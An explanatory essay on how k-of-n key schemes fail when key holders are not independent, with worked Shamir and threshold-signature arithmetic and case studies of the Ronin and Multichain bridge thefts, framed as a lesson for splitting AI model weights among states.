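# How shared-key schemes fail when the key holders are not independent, and what that means for splitting AI weights among states

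## How a k-of-n key scheme works and what it assumes

A k-of-n key scheme, or threshold scheme, divides control of a key among n holders so that any k of them can use it together and fewer than k cannot. If one person keeps the only copy, the key can be lost with that person, or that person can steal it. Keeping several full copies gives a thief more places to find one. Rival states might want to divide control of an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for a similar reason. Anyone who has the weights in readable form can run or alter the model, so two governments that each feared what the other would do with sole possession of a very capable model might both prefer an arrangement in which neither could use it alone. Whether that arrangement would hold depends on whether the holders really are independent of one another, as the mathematics of key-splitting assumes.

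### Multisig and bridges

Most of these keys make digital signatures. A private key turns a message into a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without learning the private key. On a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, a valid signature is usually enough to move money.

A multisig is a wallet or contract that acts only when k separate keys have each signed. Each holder has a complete key rather than a share of one, and a program counts the signatures. Safe, for example, is a multisig wallet that runs as a program on a blockchain. The program computes a short fingerprint of the proposed transaction, checks that each signer is a current owner, checks each signature, and compares the number of valid approvals with the threshold, then executes or cancels the transaction. An "owner" is only an entry on a list, and the program cannot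 check whether two entries belong to the same person.

Blockchain bridges often rely on the same kind of threshold. A bridge locks assets on one blockchain and issues or releases matching assets on another. The second chain cannot directly verify deposits on the first, so many bridges rely on validators, which are computers that sign for their operators. The bridge pays out once k validators have signed a statement that a deposit arrived, so anyone who obtains k validator signatures on a false claim can make it pay out without a deposit.

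### Secret sharing

In secret sharing, a dealer who starts with the secret key splits it into n shares, so that any k of them can rebuild it and any k−1 give no information about it. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) introduces one such method with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. Using padlocks would take 462 locks, one for each possible group of five that must be kept out, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys, whereas in Shamir's scheme each carries one number.

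The idea rests on a fact from school geometry: two points fix a straight line, and one point does not. Take a 2-of-3 scheme with the secret 7, and do the arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The dealer picks a slope at random from 0 to 10, say 3, and gets the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11).

The secret is the value at x = 0. The three shareholders receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3:

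- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13, which becomes 2
- f(3) = 16, which becomes 5

Any two shareholders can now work backwards to the secret. The value goes from 10 to 2 between shareholders 1 and 2, a change of −8, which is 3 modulo 11. One step back from 10 gives 10 − 3 = 7. Shareholders 2 and 3 see a change of 3, and two steps back from 2 give 2 − 6 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. Shareholders 1 and 3 see a change of −5 over two steps. That is 6 modulo 11, or 3 per step, so they also get 7.

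A single shareholder gets nowhere. Shareholder 1 knows only that the line has the value 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0 the slope would be 10, if it were 1 the slope would be 9, and so on through all eleven candidates, each with exactly one slope to match. The dealer was equally likely to pick any of those slopes, so every secret remains as likely as it was before, however much computing power the shareholder has. Working modulo a prime matters here. With ordinary whole numbers shareholder 2 would hold 13, and since 13 is the secret plus twice the slope, the secret would have to be odd. (Eleven candidates are of course easy to guess, and working systems use enormous primes.)

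A higher threshold needs a polynomial of higher degree, because k points determine a polynomial of degree k−1. *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Davidson and colleagues, 2019) gives a 3-of-5 example, also modulo 11, using the curve 6 + 9x + 8x². The five shares are 1, 1, 6, 5 and 9. The first two holders have the same number, but this does no harm because their shares correspond to different points on the curve.

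The dealer can also replace the shares without changing the secret. With a new slope of 5, the three shares in the first example become 1, 6 and 0. A thief who combines shareholder 1's old share, 10, with shareholder 2's new share, 6, gets 3, which is not the secret. Shamir recommended replacing the shares often, because a thief cannot recover the secret by combining old shares with new ones.

Each share is as long as the secret, so for a large file such as a model's weights, it makes sense to encrypt the file and split the short encryption key into shares. Someone must also put the key back together to use it. In Shamir's example, a company's cheques require three executives' approval. The executives insert magnetic cards into a device, which rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque, and destroys the key. The device briefly holds the whole key, so someone who has tampered with it could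 get the key without having any shares.

### Threshold signatures

In a threshold signature scheme, k holders of key fragments jointly produce one signature without any of them holding the whole key. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a 2019 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a simple version for RSA, a signature method in which the signer raises the message to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a public number. Suppose the public number is 33 and the secret power is 7. With these values, adding 20 to the exponent doesn't change the remainder, so a dealer can split 7 into 12, 9 and 6, which add up to 27. To sign the message 2, the three shareholders separately compute 2¹², 2⁹ and 2⁶ modulo 33 and get 4, 17 and 31. Multiplying these together modulo 33 gives 29, which is also the remainder of the ordinary signature,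 2⁷ = 128, though none of the shareholders used the number 7.

That version needs all three shareholders. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, specifies a protocol that works for any k of n. Each participant holds a Shamir share of the signing key. In the first round, the participants publish one-time commitments. In the second, each computes its part of a signature on a message that a coordinator has sent. The coordinator adds up the parts, and the result passes the same check as a signature from one person with one key.

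Ordinary threshold signatures are compact but don't show who signed. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) distinguishes who approved a transaction from whether enough people did. A multisig shows both, because each signature belongs to a listed key. An ordinary threshold signature shows only that enough shares took part, and it looks the same whether five companies made it or one company made it with five shares. However, a leaked multisig key stays useful to the thief until its owner replaces it, whereas threshold shareholders can refresh their shares without changing the public key. In both designs, an attacker who has k keys or k current shares can approve any transaction.

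### Safety, availability and blocking sets

In a k-of-n scheme, safety means that no group of fewer than k shareholders can act, so the scheme withstands the compromise of k−1 shares. Availability means that the remaining shareholders can still act after some shares are lost, and at most n−k shares can be lost. NIST qualifies this limit with "ideally" because some protocols tolerate fewer losses.

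Any n−k+1 shareholders form a blocking set, because if they refuse, only k−1 remain, too few to act. In a 5-of-9 scheme, any five can act or block. In a 7-of-9 scheme, any three can block. Shamir thought threshold schemes well suited to groups of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", but saw that giving each member a veto could paralyse the group. He proposed choosing k and n so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block action.

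Raising k buys safety with availability, and Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, put a formula to the exchange. They take an owner with funds worth V, a chance p that the owner can gather enough signatures and a chance q that a thief can. If both can, a coin toss decides who gets the money. The expected loss is then

½V·p·q + V(1 − p),

where the first term is theft and the second is lockout. Both chances fall as the ratio k/n rises, the owner's at a rate a and the thief's at a rate b, and the best ratio comes out as √((b − a)/ab). For a = 1 and b = 2.5 that is about 0.77, between 3-of-4 and 4-of-5. Anything that makes theft harder, or makes it easier for owners to keep hold of their own keys, justifies a higher threshold. Common practice is a little lower, at 2-of-3 or 3-of-5.

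### Who holds the shares

Ray and Saraswathi state that in their model only the number of signatures an attacker has matters, not which ones. Shamir's proof also considers only the number of pieces. It assumes an opponent who already has k−1 pieces and shows that they are useless, but it doesn't address how the opponent got them or how hard it would be to get another. FROST's security likewise depends on the attacker corrupting fewer participants than the threshold, and the protocol doesn't cover how participants are chosen.

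I would not call this an oversight, and cryptographers do not hide it.

The proofs hold only under a condition that whoever picks the shareholders must meet. NIST warns that designers easily leave their assumptions about participants' identities unstated, and describes the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many and so breaks any fixed threshold. It also distinguishes independent compromises from those with a common cause, and lists ways shareholders can differ, including operating system, vendor, processor design, location and access control. Security reviews do not necessarily cover these matters. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites cryptographers to submit schemes for public study and requires a security analysis of each scheme's logical specification, while comments on the security of a deployment are welcome but optional.

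Some schemes specify which combinations of shareholders may act, not just how many. For example, a scheme may require one shareholder from each of three groups, but somebody still has to decide who belongs in which group.

### Independent compromises and the effective threshold

The case for a threshold usually rests, openly or not, on a calculation with independent risks. Suppose an attacker has the same chance p of compromising each shareholder, and success against one makes success against another no more likely. The chance of getting at least k of the n shares is

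P = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i shareholders out of n. For a 5-of-9 scheme with p = 5%, the term for exactly five compromises is 126 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95⁴, or about 0.0032%. The terms for six to nine add very little, and the total is about 0.0033%, or 1 in 30,000. One key in one place would carry a risk of 1 in 20.

The same formula gives the risk of lockout, if each shareholder also has an independent 5% chance of losing their share. With nine shareholders the two risks trade places as k rises:

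| Scheme | Compromises withstood | Losses withstood | Smallest blocking set | Chance of theft | Chance of lockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-9 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 39 million |
| 5-of-9 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 7-of-9 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 39 million | 1 in 120 |

These figures get worse over time, because compromises accumulate unless someone refreshes the shares. Once each shareholder's chance of being compromised passes 50%, a 5-of-9 scheme is easier to break than a single key, which is one reason Brandão and colleagues caution that a threshold does not by itself imply better security.

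Dependence between shareholders does far more damage. If each shareholder still has a 5% risk, but there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a shared failure, such as a flaw in software that all nine run, the total risk is about thirty times the original 1 in 30,000. Nearly all of it comes from the shared flaw. Moving to 9-of-17 would reduce the independent part of the risk again, but not the part from the flaw. Shareholders are correlated when one event can affect them together. For correlated shareholders the formula is wrong, and it usually understates the risk by a wide margin.

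The effective threshold, the smallest number of separate compromises that yields k shares, is a more accurate measure of a scheme's security than k. Ray and Saraswathi treat 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as equivalent because the ratio is the same, a simplification they acknowledge. If each holder has one share and an independent 5% risk of compromise, the risk that an attacker gets enough shares is 0.73% for 2-of-3 and 0.0086% for 4-of-6. But if three people hold two shares each in the 4-of-6 scheme, compromising any two of them yields four shares, so the effective threshold is two and the risk rises to 0.73%.

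Shamir deliberately gave some people more than one share. In one variant of his cheque scheme, each executive gets one share, each vice-president two and the president three, so the president can sign alone. The company knows this and intends it. Concentrated shares become a problem when the people relying on the scheme still assume that k separate parties must agree. This happened with the Ronin bridge, where in 2022 one company could produce five of the nine signatures, enough to approve a withdrawal.

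The effective threshold is easy to work out when each shareholder depends on only one thing. It is the number of groups needed to reach k shares, when the shares are grouped by who controls them and counted from the largest group down. If nine shares fall into groups of three, three, one, one and one, and k is five, compromising the two largest groups yields six shares, so the effective threshold is two. In practice the groupings overlap. The same nine shareholders may divide differently by employer, by hosting company and by the government that can give them orders, and an attacker can combine these routes. If nine unrelated companies all run the same signing program, a burglar has to break into five of them, but an attacker who exploits a flaw in the program needs only that flaw. The effective threshold is the smallest number of compromises that works, so here it is one.

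## Ronin, 2022: one company could produce five of nine signatures

Sky Mavis, a Vietnamese company, makes Axie Infinity, an online game in which players buy, breed and battle digital creatures and can sell their winnings for cryptocurrency. The game first ran on Ethereum, a large public blockchain where a transaction could cost tens of dollars and take minutes or even days. In 2021 Sky Mavis moved it to its own blockchain, Ronin. *The Axie Infinity hack* (White, 2022) explains that a handful of known operators confirmed Ronin's transactions, which was quicker and cheaper than having thousands of strangers compete to do it, but less decentralised.

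Players also needed to move money in and out, so Sky Mavis built a bridge to Ethereum. The bridge's contract on Ethereum held players' ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency) and USDC, a token pegged to the dollar, and released them when five of Ronin's nine validators signed the withdrawal.

### The fifth signature

Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. Another belonged to Axie DAO, a community-run organisation that supports the game. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis chose a threshold of five because some validators kept falling behind the chain or getting stuck while synchronising, and a higher threshold would have made withdrawals wait for them. The effective threshold was two from the start, because an attacker needed to compromise only Sky Mavis and any one of the other five validators.

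In November 2021 the game had so many players that Sky Mavis asked Axie DAO to help it distribute transactions with no fee for players. Axie DAO put Sky Mavis on an allowlist, which let the company sign various transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody took Sky Mavis off the list.

The effective threshold fell to one company on the day Axie DAO gave its permission. Accounts of the theft tend to focus on the failure to revoke that permission in December, but revoking it then would still have left a month of exposure, instead of more than four.

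### The theft

Sky Mavis reported in its April 2022 Ronin postmortem, *Back to Building*, that its staff were under constant spear-phishing attacks, which use fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient. One employee was deceived, and the attacker used that person's access to get into the company's IT systems and from there reached the four validators.

The old permission was still in force, so the attacker could get the fifth signature from Axie DAO's validator through Sky Mavis's gas-free RPC node. An RPC node is a server that passes requests from wallets and other programs to a blockchain, and "gas" is the transaction fee.

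Ronin's reports only outline this last step, and they are not quite consistent. In one place the company writes that the attacker hacked five private keys, and in another that the attacker obtained the Axie DAO signature through the node. If the second account is right, Axie DAO's key may never have left its owner. The contract accepts the signature either way, but the difference matters to anyone checking whether shareholders are independent, because an attacker can obtain a signature without stealing the key.

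On 23 March 2022 the attacker withdrew 173,600 ETH and 25.5 million USDC in two transactions, together worth roughly $620 million. Sky Mavis noticed on 29 March, after a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ETH. The company admits that it had no proper system for monitoring large outflows. White called the six-day delay "jaw-dropping" and said it would be no better if Sky Mavis had known earlier, because it would then have let people keep depositing money into a bridge that could not repay them. The bridge's design did not help, because five signatures were enough to approve a withdrawal without the other four validators.

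The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea on 14 April. It named Lazarus Group and APT38, two labels for hackers associated with the North Korean state (UPI, 2022). The following month the U.S. Treasury described Lazarus as state-sponsored and sanctioned Blender.io, which had processed over $20.5 million of the proceeds. Blender.io mixed customers' coins together to hide where they came from, and was the first such service the Treasury had sanctioned.

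### Why an audit would have missed it

The contract paid out as programmed because five of its listed keys had validly signed. Like any multisig, it could not detect that one intruder had produced all five signatures.

A contract audit checks whether the code can release funds without the required signatures. The Ronin theft required no such flaw, because the fault was a permission between two organisations' servers, outside the contract. An auditor who inspected the list of validators would have found the same nine different keys in October 2021 and in March 2022.

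In *Linked By An Unstable Bridge* (2022), Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) likewise concluded that the hackers exploited no specific software vulnerability and that the root cause was poor governance. Sky Mavis's early description of the attack as "socially engineered, rather than a technical flaw" is only partly right. Phishing accounts for four of the signatures, but the fifth depended on a setting that somebody could have found and changed.

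The bridge failed again in August 2024. According to the audit firm Three Sigma, an upgrade had left the minimum vote weight at zero, so any signature was enough to pass the check. About $11.8 million left the bridge before Ronin paused it, as reported in The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024). It was taken by "white hats", hackers who exploit a flaw in order to report it, and they returned the money for a $500,000 bounty. No validator had to be compromised or dishonest, and a careful audit of the upgrade could have caught the error.

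Leftover permissions are harder to catch because nothing goes wrong until somebody abuses them. Axie DAO still had its key, its validator still signed, and withdrawals went through as usual. Sky Mavis and Axie DAO had set up the permission to spare players a fee, a reason unrelated to the bridge, and they may well not have asked what it did to the 5-of-9 threshold. Axie DAO was an unsurprising source for the favour because it existed to support Sky Mavis's game, and key holders who are already close are the most likely to lend each other signing power.

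### The odds when one company holds several keys

A 5-of-9 scheme's 1-in-30,000 chance of theft assumes nine separate parties, each with an independent 5% risk. Sky Mavis was one party with four keys, so the calculation needs six parties instead of nine. An attacker succeeds by compromising Sky Mavis and at least one of the other five, or by compromising all five others without Sky Mavis:

P = 0.05 × (1 − 0.95⁵) + 0.95 × 0.05⁵ ≈ 1.13%.

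The second term is about 3 in 10 million. Once Axie DAO had delegated its signature to Sky Mavis, compromising Sky Mavis was enough, and an attacker's chance of getting five signatures rose to 5%.

| Who can produce the nine signatures | Separate compromises needed | Chance of theft | Compared with nine separate parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine parties, one each | 5 | 0.0033% | 1 |
| One party with four, five parties with one each | 2 | 1.1% | 340 times |
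| The same, with a fifth signature delegated to the first party | 1 | 5% | 1,500 times |

In the last row, the bridge is no better protected than it would be by a single key held by one company. Giving one company four keys, which was public, deliberate and permanent, had already multiplied the risk by 340. The delegation then multiplied it by a little over four. If Axie DAO had revoked its permission on time, the risk would still have been 1 in 88 on these assumptions.

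The 5% figure is only an illustration, and the multiples depend on it. If each party's risk were 20%, which may be more realistic for companies that a state's hackers constantly phish, the chance of theft would be 2% with nine separate parties and 20% with Ronin's arrangement. The multiple would shrink from 1,500 to 10, so independence reduces risk by the largest factor when the individual holders are already careful.

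### Would more validators have prevented it?

On 31 March, Sky Mavis wrote that the "root cause of our attack was the small validator set", and in its postmortem it stated that adding validators had fixed the vulnerability. CSA repeated this explanation and contrasted Ronin's five-of-nine threshold with Ethereum's 300,000 validators. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, more carefully claimed that more nodes would presumably have prevented the hack if they had been spread across more community-run or third-party projects and had run several different software clients.

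The two claims differ when the same operators run the new validators. Suppose Ronin had been ten times larger, with 90 validators and a threshold of 50. Sky Mavis would run 40, Axie DAO 10, and the other four operators 10 each. With the same forgotten permission, phishing the same employee would give the attacker 50 signatures. The validator set would no longer be small, but the chance of theft would still be 5%.

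The table compares this with other changes, again with a 5% risk per party. The two rows with 21 validators assume that twelve new, fully independent operators join the original nine.

| Arrangement | Signatures from compromising Sky Mavis | Signatures needed | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin as it was in March 2022 | 5 | 5 | 5% |
| 90 validators, everything in proportion | 50 | 50 | 5% |
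| 21 validators, threshold left at five | 5 | 5 | 5.1% |
| 21 validators, threshold raised to eleven | 5 | 11 | 1 in 250,000 |
| 9 validators, permission revoked | 4 | 5 | 1.1% |
| 9 validators, threshold raised to eight | 5 | 8 | 1 in 42,000 |

Adding validators would have helped only if someone other than Sky Mavis controlled them and the threshold rose with their number, but then it would have helped a great deal. Adding validators while leaving the threshold at five would have slightly weakened security, because a thief would still need only five keys and would have more to choose from.

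Raising the threshold to six or revoking the permission would also have stopped this attacker, without any new validators, by leaving them one signature short. They might then have phished someone else, which is why the revoked-permission row still shows 1.1%.

The 8-of-9 scheme looks good by this measure, but it lets any two validators block withdrawals, and Sky Mavis, with four, can do so alone. If each party also has a 5% chance of losing its keys, the chance of lockout rises from 1.1% under the old threshold to about 7%. Sky Mavis had originally picked a low threshold to avoid this sort of problem.

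### What Sky Mavis changed

The company nonetheless raised the threshold to eight as soon as it discovered the theft. It also paused the bridge and began moving its validators to new infrastructure, and it had replaced all the old ones by 31 March. Its published list of immediate actions doesn't mention removing the Axie DAO permission, though replacing the machines may have removed it.

By late April Ronin had 11 validators, with three more about to join. The target was 21 within three months and more than 100 in the long run. In Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers 'Made Some Trade-offs' That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach*, Sky Mavis concedes that it had cut corners "while racing for mainstream adoption". According to the article, the new validators would come from partners, community members and long-term allies. Adding separate organisations is better than Sky Mavis running more machines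 itself, but Axie DAO was also a separate organisation and a close ally.

The bridge reopened at the end of June 2022, after one internal and two external audits, with protections that did not depend on the number of validators. Ronin announced that ordinary withdrawals would need signatures from 70% of validators, and withdrawals of $1 million or more would need 90%. For withdrawals of $10 million or more, a person would also have to review the request over seven days. Both of the March withdrawals were well above $10 million. Smaller withdrawals had a daily limit of $50 million, though an administrator could reset it. A human reviewer is in effect one more key holder, and adds protection only if someone who has broken into the company can't also impersonate or deceive the reviewer.

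Users got their money back, mostly from the company. Sky Mavis raised $150 million in a round led by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and covered the rest from its own and Axie Infinity's balance sheets and the founding team's funds. But the Axie DAO treasury owned 56,000 of the stolen ETH, about a third, and Sky Mavis left that part uncovered while it worked with law enforcement to recover the funds. The Block's *From hack to OP Stack* (2026) reports that U.S. law enforcement and the tracing firm Chainalysis recovered $30 million and that Norway returned another $5.7 million in 2024, together about 6% of the loss.

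### The bridge since then

Ronin reached its target of 21 validators but not its goal of 100. By 2024 the bridge had 22 operators, according to Three Sigma, and a withdrawal needed approval from 70% of them. In October 2024 the validators voted to hand the bridge to an outside service, Chainlink's Cross-Chain Interoperability Protocol (CCIP), which won ten votes to its nearest rival's three. The move finished in April 2025, when Ronin reported that more than $450 million in tokens had left the old bridge. Under CCIP, several networks of node operators validate each transfer, and another network monitors them.

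In May 2026 Ronin gave up its validators and became a "layer 2", a blockchain that relies on Ethereum for part of its security. Ronin paid out the standard validators' stakes and asked the governing validators to vote to renounce their roles.

L2BEAT, a group that tracks how such networks work, reports in *Ronin* that the new official bridge that came with Ronin's move to layer 2 was empty as of October 2026. Users' funds were in Chainlink's pools and, to a smaller extent, still in the old bridge contract. Whether most of the money is safe therefore depends on Chainlink's operators, and users now have to ask how independent those operators are, as they once did about Ronin's validators.

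The empty bridge has its own 5-of-6 multisig, which Ronin shares with Conduit, the company that carried out the migration. Its signers can replace the bridge's code with no delay. If two companies hold all six keys between them, an attacker who breaks into both can produce the five signatures, so the effective threshold is at most two companies.

The old contract still releases funds when enough of the remaining bridge operators approve, with votes weighted by stake. But a separate 3-of-5 multisig can replace the program that counts those votes, again with no delay. Anyone who obtained three of these five keys could change the count and release funds without any operator's signature. However many operators Ronin added to the old bridge, the effective threshold would therefore be at most three keys.

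## Multichain, 2023: every signing node in one person's account

Anyone who looked up Ronin's validators could see that Sky Mavis ran four of the nine. Users of Multichain, another bridge, had no similar way to check its signers, because it used threshold signatures, which don't show who signed. They had to rely on what the company told them.

Multichain called its signers MPC nodes, after multi-party computation, which lets several computers calculate a result together while each keeps its input secret. Each node held a fragment of the bridge's key. Fantom Foundation, which developed the Fantom blockchain, later sued Multichain. It argued that the bridge's user agreement had promised nodes "incapable of one-person control" (*Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another*, Singapore High Court, 2024).

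When Multichain shut down on 14 July 2023, it told users in a closing statement, which Binance reproduced, that the node servers "were actually running under Zhaojun's personal cloud server account". Zhaojun is the alias of its chief executive. The nodes had operators with their own access keys, but when the team contacted them after Zhaojun disappeared, it learned that those keys had been revoked, and nobody else could log in to the account. Counting the operators would have suggested several independent signers, even though one person rented all the servers.

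### From the arrest to the shutdown

Chinese police took Zhaojun from his home on 21 May 2023. White traced the first complaints about stuck transfers to the same day. Multichain blamed a slow node upgrade, then "force majeure", and at the end of the month admitted it could not reach its chief executive. It could not maintain the servers without him, and it suspended service for more than ten blockchains.

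On 4 June, Zhaojun's family got into the cloud account with login details saved on his home computer. They let Multichain's engineers use that computer, in person, to repair two parts of the service. The engineers had no other way into the signing nodes.

On 6 July more than $125 million left the bridge without authorisation. Chainalysis (2023), in *New updates, 7/19/23*, traced nearly $120 million of it to the bridge that served Fantom. According to Zhaojun's sister, the cloud platform showed a login from Kunming, in south-west China, and a series of operations that moved the money. On 9 July she transferred the assets left in another of the bridge's pools to two addresses of her own, and later told the team she had done it to preserve them. Police detained her on 13 July. The team then gave up, partly because Zhaojun had also controlled all its operating funds. It could not take its own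 website offline.

Multichain's users suffered both theft and lockout. One account could move the funds, and losing one person was enough to stop maintenance, so the effective threshold and the smallest blocking set were both one. The trouble began with an arrest rather than a theft of keys.

### Who moved the money

Nobody has publicly established who made the July withdrawals. Chainalysis thought they looked like either a hack or a "rug pull", a theft by a project's own people. Whoever took the money kept a large part of it in USDC and similar tokens, which thieves usually swap within hours because the issuers can freeze them. The issuers, Circle and Tether, froze about $65 million. Leaving the money in those tokens might suggest that whoever took it did not expect to be treated as a thief, or was just careless.

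DL News' *Crypto bridge Multichain says it's ceasing operations after CEO and sister arrested* noted that Multichain did not say whether the police had moved the funds or an outsider had broken in. The Fantom Foundation has said that the police investigation of Multichain and its founder was in Kunming, the same city as the login. This fits a transfer by officials, but it is weak evidence, because an internet address shows where a connection seems to come from, not who is using it. The login report is also second-hand, because the team got it from the CEO's sister.

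The courts have not settled the matter either. Multichain never appeared in the Singapore case, so the judge relied mainly on Fantom's account of the facts and made no finding on its merits. The Block's *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators* (2025) reports that the U.S. Justice Department told Circle it would lift its seizure warrant because it could not identify the hackers. In October 2025 a New York bankruptcy court still ordered Circle to keep three addresses frozen while liquidators in Singapore try to recover the $63 million of USDC in them.

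The total is uncertain. Fantom Foundation and The Block both put it at about $210 million, which would leave roughly $85 million for the sister's transfers. DL News put her transfers alone at $220 million, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

The culprit's identity makes little difference to the security of the scheme, because the police, a relative, an insider or an outside hacker would each have needed access to only one cloud account.

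Mikko Ohtamaa, an independent security researcher, told DL News that an audit could easily have discovered Multichain's reliance on a single cloud account or legal entity. He wanted future audits to cover the legal entities behind the keys and the chance that someone seizes the keys by physical force. An auditor with access to the hosting contracts could certainly have found the problem, but users and other outsiders with only blockchain data could not. Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand (2026) describe the same difficulty in *Lessons Not Learned*. When they told bridge operators that a single-key account controlled their funds, the most common objection was that a multisig or MPC protected the key off the chain. That may have been true, but chain data cannot confirm it.

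Multichain's users had one earlier warning. In July 2021, when the bridge was still called Anyswap, its signing software used the same number in two signatures when each needed a new one. Anyone who sees two such signatures can calculate the private key, and a thief did so and stole $7.9 million without compromising any node.

### Harmony, Orbit, Force Bridge and AFX

Ahmadvand and colleagues, who work for the Monad Foundation, a blockchain organisation, collected other thefts in which attackers obtained enough signatures to approve a withdrawal. Four of these thefts resemble the Multichain case to varying degrees.

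Harmony's Horizon bridge lost $100 million in June 2022. Two signatures were enough to release funds, but accounts differ on how many signers there were. The bridge is usually described as 2-of-5, whereas Ahmadvand and colleagues read 2-of-4 from the contract as it stood before the theft. If each signer had an independent 5% risk of compromise, the chance of theft would be 2.3% with five signers and 1.4% with four. Both are high enough that Harmony's low threshold explains the loss without any hidden link between the signers.

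An attacker took $82 million from Orbit Bridge on 31 December 2023 using valid release signatures. Reports suggested that too few people held the signing keys, but the operator disputes that anyone stole validator keys, and how the attacker got the signatures remains unresolved. Orbit is therefore not a proven case of shared control.

The evidence is firmer for Force Bridge, which lost $3.8 million in June 2025. Its contract required approval from three of four validators, and one firm, Magickbase, ran them. *Attack Patterns in Cross-chain Bridges* (Samiha, Rahman and Mukta, 2026) adds that the attacker got the keys through malicious code planted in the system that deployed the bridge's software. Because the validators shared a deployment system, the attacker did not need to break into them one at a time.

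AFX, a trading platform, lost about $24 million from its bridge in July 2026. The bridge had seven validators and a two-thirds threshold, so a withdrawal needed five signatures. AFX ran all seven validators and managed them with Ansible, a tool for configuring many servers at once. The attacker used that management system to compromise five keys. If seven independent operators had each faced a 5% risk of compromise, the chance of losing at least five keys would have been about 1 in 166,000, compared with 1 in 20 for a single company with the same risk running all seven. This account comes from AFX's own post-mortem, and Ahmadvand and colleagues have only medium confidence in their sourcing for the incident.

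### How common this is

The same researchers catalogued 72 bridge incidents between June 2021 and July 2026, with reported losses of $3.52 billion. AI agents gathered reports from public databases and security firms, and the researchers verified each entry. If a bridge's code had worked as designed, they classed the incident as a failure of "posture", meaning the way people had set the bridge up. Of the 29 such failures, the kind that caused the largest losses was the theft of enough signer keys to approve a withdrawal, with 11 cases and $1.095 billion lost. Code bugs caused more incidents and $1.933 billion in losses, but set-up failures have accounted for 88% of reported losses since 2023. Over the whole period, they account for 75% of losses after deducting recovered money.

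The 11 thefts do not all involve hidden dependence between signers:

| Bridge | Date | Loss | What let the attacker reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin | March 2022 | $540M | One company could produce five of nine signatures |
| Mixin | September 2023 | $200M | Reportedly, signing material in one cloud database |
| Multichain | July 2023 | $126M | All nodes in one cloud account |
| Harmony | June 2022 | $100M | Two signatures were enough |
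| Orbit | December 2023 | $82M | Reportedly, concentrated signers; disputed |
| AFX | July 2026 | $24M | One management system for all validators |
| Garden Finance | October 2025 | $11M | A single key |
| Poly Network | July 2023 | $4.4M | Signers' keys all in one build system |
| Force Bridge | June 2025 | $3.8M | One firm ran the validators |
| Shibarium | September 2025 | $2.4M | Ten of twelve keys in one cloud account |
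| QANX | October 2022 | $1.2M | A single key |

In eight of them, signers that looked separate reportedly shared an operator, an account or a system. Those eight account for about $983 million, or 90% of the total. Without Mixin and Orbit, where the facts are less certain, the other six account for 64% of the total. Ronin alone is about half of the category, so the percentages depend heavily on one theft.

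In a separate study, Samiha and colleagues examined 48 incidents between January 2022 and August 2026, with losses of $2.676 billion. They attribute 13 incidents and $1.072 billion, or 40.1% of losses, to "credential seizure", in which an unauthorised person uses genuine keys. That share rises to 71.9% without three thefts that they value by the unbacked tokens the attackers created, so it depends a lot on how one prices such tokens.

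The two totals are almost equal only by coincidence. Samiha and colleagues classify thefts by what the attacker did, so they group stolen administrator keys, such as those of the bridges ALEX Lab and Seedify, with stolen validator keys. Ahmadvand and colleagues classify thefts by which part of the system failed, and count administrator keys separately. Samiha and colleagues also exclude custodial platforms, and their three incidents for 2023 total only $213 million, too little to include both Multichain and Mixin's $200 million loss. They value the Ronin theft at $625 million, against $540 million in the other catalogue, probably because the price of ether rose between the theft and its discovery.

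The two groups could classify the same theft differently. Shibarium's attacker had the ten keys but also used a flash loan, money borrowed and repaid within one transaction, to briefly inflate the stake behind them. Ahmadvand and colleagues classify this as theft of signer keys. Samiha and colleagues classify it as economic manipulation, because the keys would not have met the threshold without the borrowed stake. Samiha and colleagues also put Force Bridge under hijacked infrastructure but AFX under seized credentials. Their own rule puts credentials taken through a bridge's infrastructure in the infrastructure category, so AFX arguably belongs there too.

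These classifications involve some judgement, and neither group had two people classify every incident independently. In their appendix, Ahmadvand and colleagues label two further incidents, Anyswap in 2021 and Gravity Bridge in 2026, as thefts of signer keys, but they leave both out of their headline figure of 11. Including them would raise the total to about $1,108 million.

Both catalogues also stop before September 2026, when attackers took $320 million in bitcoin from the Liquid Network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers drain $320 million in Bitcoin from Liquid Network*. *Hackers Return 85% of Stolen Bitcoin from Last Week's Bridge Attack* (Okoth, 2026) reports that they returned most of it after the developer patched the bridge. The patch suggests a flaw in the code, in which case the incident would not count as key theft but would add considerably to total losses.

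A larger gap is that neither group has data on bridges that were not robbed. If most bridges have signers who share an operator or a cloud account, most robbed bridges will too, even if sharing makes no difference to the risk. The catalogues therefore show how often shared control appears in large thefts, but not how much it raises the chance of one.

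## WazirX, Bybit and KelpDAO: approvers deceived through a shared screen or data feed

At Ronin and Multichain, whoever took the money controlled the keys or the machines that used them. A thief can also leave every key with its proper holder and trick the holders into signing the wrong thing.

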